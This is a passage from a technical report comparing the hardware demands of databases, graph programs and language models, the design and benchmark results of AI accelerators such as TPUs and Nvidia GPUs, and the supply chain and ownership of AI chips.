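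Server CPUs also contain hardware that many of these programs cannot use. Each core of Intel's Xeon X5670, a six-core server chip, can complete four instructions per cycle and look ahead over a window of 128 instructions. On programs for web search, video streaming and similar services, it typically completed between 0.6 and 1.1 instructions per cycle. The chip has 12 megabytes of shared cache, but capacity above 4 to 6 megabytes made little difference. Running two threads on each core increased the number of instructions completed by 39% to 69%.

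The Xeon results show that web services would do better with a larger number of simpler cores. For these services at least, this weakens the inference that the CPU is already close to what servers need because it has lasted so long in them. TPC-C made even poorer use of the chip, which stalled more than 80% of the time. But a chip with simpler cores would still be a CPU, with caches, branch prediction and some out-of-order execution. Its designers would add more threads, as GPU designers did, but would have no reason to add matrix units or make groups of threads perform the same instruction.

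### Graph programs

Profiles of graph programs give little support for grouping them with language models, as people sometimes do, as work that needs accelerators. Beamer, Asanović and Patterson (2015), in *Locality Exists in Graph Processing*, used hardware counters to study three sets of high-performance graph programs on a conventional server with two Intel Ivy Bridge processors. The programs made little use of the arithmetic units or the memory bandwidth, whereas most programs that spend their time moving data use all the bandwidth available.

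The processor's look-ahead window helps explain how both can be idle. A core can have several reads under way only if it finds them within the window. If one instruction in 60 needs data from main memory, a window of 128 instructions contains about two such reads, and the core must wait for the older one before it can look much further ahead. When the reads follow a chain of pointers, the core cannot overlap them at all.

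The paper's title refers to locality, a program's tendency to use data that it used recently or data stored near it. Graph programs have enough locality for caches to help a lot. In a social network, for example, a few people have very many links, so a search keeps returning to their records. Beamer and colleagues suggest that making better use of the existing bandwidth could be as effective as reducing the amount of data that moves.

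A graph search therefore uses memory much more like a database transaction than like a language model. However, its supply of parallel work is less steady. A bank always has many customers' transactions to process at once, while a search that spreads outwards from one person may have five people to examine at the first step and millions at the fourth. The work is also uneven, because one person may have ten links and the next a million. Threads that finish early sit idle, which makes it hard to keep enough reads under way to use the full bandwidth of high-bandwidth memory.

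Graph neural networks mix the two patterns. They attach a list of numbers to each item in a graph, and each layer updates these lists in two steps. For each item, the layer first follows the links to collect the lists of all the linked items and adds them together. It then multiplies the sum by a table of parameters that all the items share, which is ordinary matrix multiplication.

If an item has ten links, each leading to a list of 256 two-byte numbers, adding up the ten lists takes about 2,560 operations, and multiplying the result by a 256-by-256 table takes 131,072. Following the links and adding the lists accounts for only 2% of the arithmetic but about 85% of the memory traffic. This step reads 5,120 bytes from scattered places and writes 512, while the multiplication reads and writes 1,024 bytes in all, provided that the shared table stays on the chip. Even the multiplication performs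 only 128 operations per byte, which is below the H100's balance point of 295, so faster arithmetic units would not speed up either step.

An accelerator should still handle this better than a search for friends of friends. Each link leads to 512 bytes of useful data, where a search might need only eight, so the chip can fill its memory channels with about 3,300 reads under way instead of 200,000. The number of layers is also fixed, which sets the number of rounds of collecting in advance. The balance between the steps varies from one network to another, shifting towards multiplication as the lists get longer and towards collecting as the number of links per item grows.

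### Language models

Matrix multiplications account for almost all of a language model's operations, but the other steps can take a much larger share of its running time than of its operations. Operation counts and the H100's specifications give a rough estimate of this share. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, a layer that represents each word by a list of *d* numbers typically has about 12*d*² parameters, so its matrix multiplications take about 24*d*² operations per word. Between these multiplications, the layer rescales its lists, adds them together and applies a simple function to each number, which takes roughly 60*d* operations per word. If each of these steps reads its input from main memory and writes its result back, together they move about 36*d* bytes per word.

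| Per word, in one layer | *d* = 1,024 | *d* = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps' share of operations | 0.24% | 0.03% |
| Time for matrix multiplications | 25 nanoseconds | 1,630 nanoseconds |
| Time for small steps | 11 nanoseconds | 88 nanoseconds |
| Small steps' share of time | 30% | 5% |

These are best-case times for training or processing a long text, when the chip handles many words at once. They leave out the step in which the model compares each word with earlier ones. In the narrower model, doubling the speed of the matrix units would make the layer only about 1.5 times as fast. Programmers can speed up the small steps by combining several, so that the numbers stay on the chip until all are done.

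A trained language model reads the user's prompt all at once and then generates its answer one word at a time, and these two stages put very different demands on the hardware. A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 120 trillion operations to read a 2,000-word prompt, and the same number to write a 2,000-word answer for one user. An H100 running at its peak could read the prompt in 0.12 seconds, because it fetches each parameter once and uses it for all 2,000 words. Writing the answer would take at least 36 seconds, because the chip has to fetch the parameters again for every word, which takes 18 milliseconds each time.

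Serving many users together narrows this gap, but memory capacity limits how many will fit. Suppose the model has 48 layers and stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each word of a conversation. Each word then takes up about 197 kilobytes, and a conversation of 8,000 words about 1.6 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the parameters take up 60, which leaves room for 12 conversations. To generate the next word for all 12 users, the chip must read the parameters and all 12 conversations once. It therefore performs about nine operations per byte read, or 3% of its peak speed.

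An operator can make room for more conversations by spreading the parameters over several accelerators or by storing the numbers in fewer bits. Spreading the parameters requires fast links, because the accelerators have to exchange results at every layer. An operator can also process prompts on one set of machines and generate words on another. A processor with plenty of bandwidth but modest arithmetic speed can generate words well, even if it is poor at training.

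### CPU work in AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its requests, for example by running code or searching files, and returns the results. The model runs on accelerators, but most of that software runs on CPUs. Agents therefore add irregular, branching work to a job that would otherwise run mostly on accelerators.

A coding agent might write a command of 100 words and then wait while a CPU core tests the program for 30 seconds. On the H100 serving 12 conversations, writing the command takes about 2.4 seconds, so the agent spends 93% of this cycle waiting for the CPU. An accelerator twice as fast would shorten the cycle by less than 4%.

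The accelerator can serve other agents during the tests. Keeping it busy would take about 150 CPU cores running tests, assuming that tests last 30 seconds and that the operator moves the waiting agents' conversations out of the accelerator's memory in negligible time. If tests lasted one second, five cores would be enough, so the number of CPUs that agents need depends heavily on what they are doing. In either case, running more agents requires more of both kinds of processor. A limit on accelerators would still limit the number of agents, even if each agent spent most of its time on a CPU.

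### Comparing the workloads

The table below combines the measured behaviour of databases and graph programs with the calculated figures for neural networks.

| Workload | Parallelism | Memory access | Operations per byte | Precision | Need for fast links between chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions | Many requests, each taking its own path | Scattered | Low; delay matters more | Exact | Low if each transaction stays on one machine |
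| Graph search | Changes from step to step | Scattered, with some reuse | Low; delay matters more | Exact | High if the graph spans several machines |
| Graph neural network | High, but uneven | Scattered, then regular | About 0.5 when collecting, 128 when multiplying | Exact links, rounded values | High if the graph spans several machines |
| Language model: training | Very high and uniform | Regular | Hundreds or thousands | Mostly 16 bits or fewer | Very high for large models |
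| Language model: reading a prompt | Very high and uniform | Regular | Hundreds or thousands | 16 bits or fewer | High if the model spans several chips |
| Language model: generating words | One word at a time for each user | Regular | About 1 for one user, 9 for twelve | 16 bits or fewer | High if the model spans several chips |

Training language models and reading prompts are the only workloads here that combine regular memory access with high arithmetic intensity throughout, and they also tolerate rounding. A bank or web company whose machines run databases and graph workloads has little use for the features that make an AI accelerator expensive. This supports exempting ordinary computing, since a rule confined to accelerators would not affect most of these companies' hardware.

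Profiles are weaker evidence of how these programs would run on other chips, because programmers wrote the programs for the chips they were measured on. Software alone can change a profile considerably. When Zhou and colleagues ran the same lookups on two databases, PostgreSQL, a traditional database, used 55% of its processor cycles to process transactions, while VoltDB used 23%. A database rewritten for a GPU might differ from both even more. A CPU stalls 80% of the time on TPC-C, but another chip would not necessarily stall less.

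Language models have the same problem in reverse, because of what Hooker calls the hardware lottery. How busy a model keeps an accelerator partly reflects how well its developers fitted it to the hardware. To measure an accelerator's gain over a CPU, engineers have to run the same job on both, with code tuned for each.

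## Comparison tests: how AI accelerators are built and how much faster they are

Google published an early and unusually detailed comparison of this kind for its first Tensor Processing Unit, which had been running in its data centres since 2015. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, timed the chip against a CPU and a GPU from the same data centres, using programs that Google's services relied on.

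### Inside the first TPU

The first TPU could only run models that had already been trained, and Google bought ordinary GPUs for training. About a quarter of the chip was a matrix unit, a 256-by-256 grid of 65,536 small circuits, or cells. Each cell could multiply two 8-bit whole numbers and add the product to a running total. Engineers call this arrangement a systolic array because numbers pulse through it from cell to cell, like blood through the body.

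Before a calculation starts, the chip loads one parameter into each cell, where it stays. The inputs then enter from the left, one for each row, and move one cell to the right each clock cycle. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its own parameter, adds the total from the cell above, and passes the new total to the cell below, until the finished totals leave at the bottom.

A two-by-two array shows the timing. Suppose its top row holds the parameters 2 and 4, its bottom row holds 1 and 6, and the inputs are 3 and 5.

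1. The 3 enters the top row and meets the 2. A total of 6 goes down.
2. The 3 moves right and meets the 4, so 12 goes down. Meanwhile the 5 enters the bottom row and meets the 1, which brings the first column to 6 + 5 = 11.
3. The 5 moves right and meets the 6, which brings the second column to 12 + 30 = 42.

The outputs, 11 and 42, match the result of ordinary matrix multiplication. The 5 has to enter one tick after the 3 so that it meets the right total, and in the full array each row starts one tick after the row above. New inputs can enter on every tick, so once the array is full, all the cells work at the same time.

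Each of the 65,536 cells does one multiplication and one addition per clock tick, and the clock runs at 700 MHz. The peak is therefore 65,536 × 2 × 700 million, or about 92 trillion operations a second.

On each tick, only 256 inputs enter the array and 256 totals leave it. If every cell fetched its own input and parameter from the chip's main buffer, the chip would need 131,072 reads per tick, and reading from a large memory takes much more energy than doing the arithmetic.

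The array does not speed up the delivery of parameters from outside the chip. These came from separate memory chips at 34 gigabytes a second, so a full set of 65,536 one-byte parameters took about 1.9 microseconds, or 1,350 ticks, to arrive. To keep the array busy, the chip had to process about 1,350 lists of inputs with each set. In roofline terms, its balance point was about 2,700 operations per byte, nine times that of the H100.

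The TPU had no caches, branch prediction or out-of-order execution. Control circuits took up 2% of the chip's area. A CPU in the same server sent it instructions, some of which kept the array busy for thousands of clock cycles.

### Google's tests of 2015 hardware

Jouppi and colleagues compared one TPU with one 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and with one of the two processors on an Nvidia K80 card. They tested the chips on six neural networks that represented 95% of Google's neural-network inference work. The table gives speeds relative to the CPU.

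| Program | GPU | TPU |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, first | 2.5 | 41.0 |
| Fully connected network, second | 0.3 | 18.5 |
| Recurrent network (for sequences such as text), first | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Recurrent network, second | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Convolutional network (for images and similar data), first | 1.6 | 40.3 |
| Convolutional network, second | 2.7 | 71.0 |
| Average, weighted by use at Google | 1.9 | 29.2 |

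The speedup varied widely between programs. The TPU's peak 8-bit speed was 35 times the CPU's, but one recurrent network ran only 20% faster. Memory bandwidth limited four of the six programs. The team calculated that the K80's type of memory would have made the TPU 3.9 times as fast on the weighted mix, or 3.2 times after including time spent communicating with the host CPU. Later TPUs have faster memory. TPU v4, which Google deployed in 2020, has three times the first chip's peak speed and 35 times its memory bandwidth.

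The TPU's advantage was also larger under tight deadlines. The developers of the first fully connected network wanted 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds, so the GPU had to process requests in small batches of 16. Under that limit, the TPU handled 225,000 requests a second, nearly 17 times the GPU's 13,461. With looser deadlines, it handled 280,000, less than 8 times the GPU's 36,465.

The CPU might have done better with more work on its software. Google ran the CPU programs in floating point, but 8-bit arithmetic made the CPU about 3.5 times as fast on the one network where the team tried it. The team also switched off the K80 GPU's faster clock mode, because the server could not have powered and cooled a full set of cards in that mode. These choices were reasonable for a company deciding what to buy in 2015, but the resulting ratios are for a GPU that had no matrix units.

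### How GPUs came to resemble the TPU

Nvidia added matrix units, which it calls "tensor cores", to its data-centre GPUs with the V100 in 2017. In each clock cycle, each of the chip's 640 tensor cores does the 64 multiplications needed to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices, and adds the result to a third matrix. Together they reach 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about eight times the speed of the chip's ordinary 32-bit circuits. The P100 had introduced HBM and NVLink, a fast connection between GPUs, a year earlier.

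Later chips then added shorter number formats, with 8-bit floating point in the H100 and 4-bit in its successor, Blackwell. Chipmakers first promoted such formats mainly for inference, but AMD (2026) describes a production-ready method for training language models in 4 bits.

Besides these matrix units, a GPU still has its older circuitry for running thousands of threads of any code a programmer writes. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), in *TPU v4*, provide data for estimating how much this circuitry adds to a chip's transistor count and power use. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 has 54 billion transistors and TPU v4 has 22 billion, although the A100's peak speed is only 13% higher. Systems of about 4,000 TPUs trained BERT, an older language model, 1.15 times as fast as A100 systems of similar size. In smaller runs of the same test, each TPU drew about half as much power as an A100. Google was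 assessing its own chip, but the training times came from published tests. Some of the A100's extra transistors serve scientific computing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of programmability.

That loss is small compared with the gap between either chip and a CPU, and the flexibility gained helps a chip stay useful as neural networks change. Recurrent networks fell from 29% of the work on Google's TPUs in 2016 to 2% in 2022, while transformers, which did not exist in 2016, rose to 57%. The 2016 figures cover inference and the 2022 figures cover training, so they are not strictly comparable, but a chip built only for the networks of 2016 would have been poorly suited to the work of 2022.

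### The present generation

The makers' specifications show that current and announced chips have become similar in design. The table uses 8-bit floating-point speeds, which raise the H100's balance point from 295 to about 590.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | HBM capacity | Memory bandwidth | Balance point (operations per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 2.0 quadrillion | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | about 590 |
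| Google Ironwood, the seventh TPU generation (2025) | 4.6 quadrillion | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s | about 620 |
| Amazon Trainium3 (2025) | 2.5 quadrillion | 144 GB | 4.9 TB/s | about 510 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 17.5 quadrillion | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | about 800 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (planned for late 2026) | 1.0 quadrillion | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 250 |

Google and Amazon use systolic arrays, while Huawei's matrix unit multiplies small blocks, as Nvidia's does. Each maker also connects its chips through its own fast network. Huawei relies on this most heavily. Its announced system for the 950DT joins 8,192 chips, partly making up for the weakness of each one.

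MLPerf Training is the main public test of several of these chips. It is run by MLCommons, an industry consortium, and the companies that make, assemble or rent out the hardware enter their own systems. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* explains that each test measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set level of quality. Entrants repeat each test, discard the best and worst times and average the rest, which still leaves an uncertainty of roughly 5% for most tests.

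One of the seven tests in the November 2026 round uses DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. It is a mixture of experts, in which a small "router" sends each word to a few of many sub-networks, so each word uses only 37 billion parameters (MLCommons, 2026). This reduces arithmetic but adds traffic between chips, since the sub-networks a word needs may be on different chips. The times below come from Nvidia (2026) and from *MLPerf Training v6.1*, by the trade publication Hardwareluxx.

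| Accelerator | Number used | Minutes to train DeepSeek-V3 to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 |
| Nvidia GB300 (the generation before Rubin) | 1,024 | 8.03 |
| Google Ironwood | 8,192 | 1.70 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 8,192 | 1.53 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 10,240 | 1.38 |

When equal numbers of chips were compared, Google's performed within about 10% of Nvidia's, so Nvidia is not the only company whose accelerators can train a model of this size efficiently. Rubin was twice as fast as its predecessor on this test but only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast on the other six. These gains are smaller than those in its specifications, which list 2.3 times the 4-bit speed and 2.75 times the memory bandwidth. Peak speed was also a poor guide to test results in Google's 2023 comparison, where TPU v4 was more than four times as fast as Graphcore's IPU on two tests, although its peak speed was only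 10% higher.

Ten times as many GB300s finished the job only 5.8 times as fast. Such losses matter for anyone planning a large cluster, but MLPerf is a limited guide to them because entrants train only part of each language model, as Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.0* explains. Machines also fail during a real run, which lasts for weeks, and a two-minute test captures little of this problem. Google found that a 4,096-chip TPU system with fixed wiring would need each of its host computers to be available 99.9% of the time to deliver reasonable output on large jobs, so it installed optical switches that route around failures.

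Participation is uneven too. Nvidia was the only maker with results on all seven tests, and its hardware ran 80% of the entries in the "closed" division, where everyone must train the same model. AMD's largest system had 128 chips, and there were no AMD results for DeepSeek-V3. Neither Amazon nor Huawei is among the 24 organisations that MLCommons names as taking part in the previous round, in June 2026. Hardwareluxx's list of accelerators in the November round doesn't include Amazon's Trainium or Huawei's Ascend either. The specifications table therefore relies on the makers' own figures for those two chips.

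MLCommons sets the rules for MLPerf and publishes the results, so MLPerf is good evidence that a system can do a certain job in a certain time. It is weaker evidence about which chip is better, because companies choose which tests to enter and how many chips to use, and the amount of tuning varies. Hardwareluxx reports that software alone made Nvidia's existing hardware 20% to 85% faster, depending on the test, so a rival's slower time may reflect less work on software. The November round also doesn't measure the gap between accelerators and CPUs, because none of the reported entries trained a model on CPUs alone.

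Companies can also pick the most flattering pair of results. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, claims that Rubin delivers more than ten times the output per watt of GB300 for AI agents, based on a newer MLPerf inference test. The Rubin result was provisional, and MLCommons had not yet verified it. The Rubin run served 1,024 requests at once on 32 chips, while the GB300 run served 48 requests on 48 chips. The comparison follows a fair rule, since both runs had to deliver at least 50 tokens (words or parts of words) a second to each user. But the gain is four times the improvement in memory bandwidth, and differences in setup and software probably explain much of the gain.

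### Hardware for following links

MLPerf included a graph neural network test in its November 2025 round, but neither 2026 round has a graph workload among its seven tests. The most similar remaining test is for recommendation systems, which choose videos or advertisements. These systems keep huge tables with a list of numbers for each word, user or product, and look up a few scattered rows for every prediction. Rubin's gain over GB300 on that test was 1.4 times, tied for the smallest among the seven.

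Google's TPUs have had a separate unit for such lookups, the SparseCore, since the second generation. Each SparseCore in TPU v4 has 16 small processors, each with its own channel to memory and able to handle several reads at once. The SparseCores account for about 5% of the chip's area and power. Jouppi and colleagues found in 2023 that one of Google's recommendation models trained five to seven times more slowly when they moved the tables to CPU memory. With SparseCores, 128 TPUs trained it 30 times as fast as a system with 576 CPUs.

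So a small addition can make an accelerator good at scattered reads. But the rows a recommendation system needs are known at the start, unlike those a graph search needs. A SparseCore therefore suits the collecting step of a graph neural network better than it suits a search.

Intel designed a processor for searches, called PIUMA, under a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Ordinary processors fetch 64 bytes from memory even when a program needs only eight, while PIUMA fetches just the eight. It also hides delays by keeping many threads ready. A prototype that Intel showed in 2023 had eight cores with 66 threads each. Intel's engineers had projected from simulations that a PIUMA machine would outperform a conventional one by 10 to 100 times on graph programs. PIUMA has remained a research prototype, so no buyer has been able to check that projection on a commercial machine.

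The British company Graphcore used "graph" mainly to mean the computation graphs that its Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU) ran. The version in Google's comparison had 1,472 cores, 900 megabytes of on-chip memory and no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Reads from on-chip memory are quick even when scattered, so Graphcore also promoted the IPU for graph neural networks and pointed to its wins in a 2022 contest for large graph datasets. The contest ranked entries by prediction accuracy, so those wins are not evidence of speed. SoftBank bought Graphcore in 2024, after the company struggled to win customers from Nvidia.

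The leading machine for searching large graphs uses neither design. Graph500 ranks supercomputers by how many links per second they cover when searching outwards from a starting point. The test repeats the search from 64 starting points and, as SPEC's *854.graph500 s* describes, checks each result for errors such as visiting an item twice. According to Nvidia, 8,192 H100s in a commercial data centre took first place on the November 2025 list, with 410 trillion links a second on a graph of 35 trillion links. Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs, led an earlier list at 139 trillion links a second with 152,064 processors. Each H100 was about 55 times as fast as each Fugaku processor, although Fugaku searched a graph twice as large.

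This is consistent with the profiles that grouped graph searches with databases, because a search uses the H100's memory bandwidth and the network, not its matrix units. A graph of this size can also supply the hundreds of thousands of simultaneous reads that each chip needs. Different machines do well on smaller graphs. On Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025) list of energy efficiency, a single 64-core machine drawing 83 watts covered 1.8 trillion links a second on a graph of about a billion links. Even at four bytes per link, reading them all would require over 7 terabytes a second. The program almost certainly skipped most of them, which the rules allow because a search need not look at links to items it has already found. A Graph500 score therefore depends on the search method as well as the hardware.

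### Ordinary chips with matrix units

Since 2023, Intel's main server CPUs have had a small matrix unit in every core. Each unit can do 1,024 16-bit operations per clock cycle, so a 56-core chip running at 2 GHz can do about 115 trillion per second. In the June 2023 MLPerf round, Intel trained BERT in 48 minutes on servers with only CPUs. BERT has about 340 million parameters, and DeepSeek-V3 has roughly 2,000 times as many in total.

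IBM put a matrix unit into the Telum processor, which it announced in 2021 for mainframes, the large computers on which many banks run their transactions. A bank can use the unit to score each payment for signs of fraud before approving it. Sending the details to a separate accelerator would add a delay that the bank may not be able to accept. Telum's unit performs about 6 trillion operations a second, which is less than 1% of an H100's 16-bit speed but enough for a small fraud model. The transactional workload uses AI hardware only for the added fraud check, and the CPU cores still find and update the records.

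The distinction between accelerators and other processors is also less clear in scientific computing. TOP500 (2026) ranks supercomputers mainly by a test of 64-bit matrix arithmetic, and a Chinese machine called LineShine took first place in June 2026. Its listing includes 304-core processors and no separate accelerators. Dividing its score by the number of processors gives about 48 trillion 64-bit operations a second for each, somewhat below the H100's peak of 67 trillion. LineShine also leads on a second test, in which scattered memory access limits the speed, but its score there is only 1% of its main score.

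Gaming cards have the same kind of matrix unit as Nvidia's data-centre chips. The table compares a gaming card with a server CPU and two generations of accelerator. The CPU's arithmetic speed comes from the calculation above, and the other figures come from the makers.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon 8480+, server CPU (2023) | 115 trillion | 0.31 TB/s |
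| Nvidia V100, data-centre GPU (2017) | 125 trillion | 0.9 TB/s |
| Nvidia RTX 5090, gaming GPU (2025) | 210 trillion | 1.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100, data-centre GPU (2022) | 989 trillion | 3.35 TB/s |

A single RTX 5090 has about half the H100's memory bandwidth, so it can generate words at about half the speed if the model fits in its 32 gigabytes of memory. The gap is wider in arithmetic speed and widest in the connection to other chips, where the RTX 5090 exchanges up to 128 gigabytes a second through a standard slot and the H100 exchanges 900 through NVLink. Large training runs need both fast arithmetic and fast connections between chips.

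Some chips are more specialised than the H100 but less useful for training. The start-up Groq, whose technology Nvidia licensed in December 2025, built an inference chip with no HBM. The chip holds parameters in 230 megabytes of very fast on-chip memory, so a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters needs more than 300 chips. Such a system can answer quickly, but it has little memory for the extra data that training produces.

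AI accelerators are therefore distinguished by how much low-precision arithmetic, memory bandwidth and communication they combine in one device, and no longer by having a matrix unit. The gap is still wide for large-scale training, where even the four-year-old H100 has about nine times the arithmetic throughput and eleven times the memory bandwidth of a server CPU. But any threshold based on these quantities will change over time. In six years, the server CPU nearly caught up with the arithmetic throughput of the V100, on which developers trained some of the largest models of its day, though it still had only a third of the V100's bandwidth.

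## Supply records: who designs, makes and owns AI accelerators

No single company makes every part of an AI accelerator, and at some stages of production there is only one supplier.

### From a design to a data centre

Google draws up the overall design of its Ironwood accelerator. Broadcom, an American chip company, turns that design into a physical layout and orders the chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that each Ironwood costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make and that Google pays Broadcom about $12,000 for it.

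| Stage | Main suppliers | Share and measure |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, then Google and Amazon | Nvidia: over 60% of AI computing power, January 2026 |
| Lithography for the finest circuits | ASML | 100% of extreme-ultraviolet machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC | At least 94% of the computing power sold in 2025 |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all; Huawei's Chinese-made supply is about 1.4% of what Nvidia needs in 2026 |
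| Packaging | TSMC | Most accelerators from Nvidia, Google and Amazon |

The fabrication figure is calculated from Epoch AI's sales estimates, which are measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines this unit as a chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100, so one Ironwood counts as 2.3. The designers that Epoch AI tracks sold more than 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Huawei and Cambricon, the two Chinese companies among them, accounted for about 560,000. TSMC makes the chips for all the other designers. Its real share is higher than 94% because it also made many of the dies (pieces of silicon) in Huawei's chips.

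At $10 to $20 a gigabyte, Ironwood's 192 gigabytes of HBM cost between $1,900 and $3,800, so memory probably makes up about half of the manufacturing cost. Chinese companies have only recently begun to make HBM. Epoch AI estimates that their 2026 output could equip about 240,000 Huawei chips with 96 gigabytes each, or 23 million gigabytes. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would need about 1.7 billion gigabytes if each carried 288 gigabytes, as its newest models do.

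TSMC packages the chip by mounting the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and the memory on an interposer. This slab of silicon connects them through thousands of very fine wires, which have to be short and dense to carry so much data. Packaging has also become the main way to build a bigger chip, since lithography limits a single die to about 850 square millimetres. TSMC plans packages 14 times that limit by 2028, up from 5.5 times in 2026.

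### Nvidia and its rivals

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design at over 90%. The 2026 figure in the table comes from *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data. The drop from over 90% to 60% overstates Nvidia's decline, because the older figure covered only GPUs and so left out TPUs, the largest rival to Nvidia's chips.

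Epoch AI's estimates put the world's total at about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The shares below follow from that total.

| Designer | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (TPU) | Several generations | Nearly 4 million | About 20% |
| Amazon (Trainium2 only) | 1.4 million | 930,000 | About 5% |
| Huawei (2024 and 2025) | 1.25 million | 710,000 | About 4% |
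| Cambricon (2024 and 2025) | 135,000 | 35,000 | 0.2% |

Google and Amazon designed chips for their own data centres. Companies that had to find outside customers have mostly done worse. Intel missed a 2024 sales target of $500 million for its Gaudi accelerators and wrote off $361 million of related inventory the next year. AMD has done better, with more than $5 billion of accelerator sales in 2024, but Nvidia took in about $100 billion from AI computing hardware in roughly the same period. Broadcom planned to begin selling Google's chips, called TPUs, to outside customers such as the AI developer Anthropic in 2026, which would be a harder test than supplying Google's own data centres.

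Design is therefore less concentrated than it was. This makes little difference to an American regulator, because Google, Amazon and AMD are subject to the same laws as Nvidia, but Chinese designers matter more.

### Huawei and Cambricon

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Epoch AI's breakdown of the 2026 figure depends on where Huawei can get memory.

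| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM from a stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of these 1.5 million chips contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and half contain no HBM of any kind. Huawei's 950PR has less than half the memory bandwidth of an H100, and Huawei sells it for processing prompts, where bandwidth matters less. In total, the chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's output in the same year.

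Huawei also has difficulty with fabrication. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer it relies on, cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines and has to make fine patterns through repeated exposures on older machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Defects are another problem, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of 665-square-millimetre dies would be flawless, compared with 45% of 400-square-millimetre dies. Huawei shrank its dies by almost exactly this much between the 910C and the 950, probably to waste fewer of them.

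Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 chips, according to the US Commerce Department, to about 805,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The lower figure may cover only chips made entirely in China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch AI's numbers, a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be almost four times Nvidia's, so the claim must start from a much lower baseline. Even so, Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's until 2028 if the company used only Chinese HBM.

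Cambricon is smaller than Huawei but growing faster. Its annual report implies that it sold about 110,000 units of its main accelerator in 2025, up from 25,000 in 2024, and Bloomberg reported a target of 500,000 chips for 2026. Its current chips are each about a quarter as fast as an H100. SMIC makes chips for both companies, so they compete for capacity at the same factories.

Both companies owe some of their growth to American policy. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, after official exports of Nvidia's chips stopped.

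### Who holds the chips

By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, a figure from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that excludes smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. Everyone else, including smaller cloud companies, universities and governments, owned roughly another quarter.

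Owners and users are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
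| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million |

The middle estimates for these five add up to 6.1 million, or about 30% of the world total. Most accelerators were therefore doing other work, such as choosing advertisements or running models for cloud customers, or were still waiting to be installed. A regulator that knew who owned every chip would know where the chips were, but would have to ask the cloud companies who was using them.

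An earlier dataset gives China a larger share. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) uses public information on about 500 systems, each with at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine of its time. By early 2025 the United States had about 75% of their total performance and China 15%. The paper counts machines by location, while Epoch AI counts chips by owner. Its dataset covers an estimated 10% to 20% of existing capacity and probably understates the American share, because Google publishes so little about its TPU clusters. American companies also bought heavily during the rest of 2025.

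In the same dataset, companies' share of AI computing performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell below 20%. The performance of the leading public systems grew 1.9-fold a year, but that of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold, a difference that compounds to a factor of about eight over six years.

Epoch AI also tracks individual data centres. At the end of November 2026 these were the largest by computing power:

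| Data centre | Chip owner | H100-equivalents | Power for computing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
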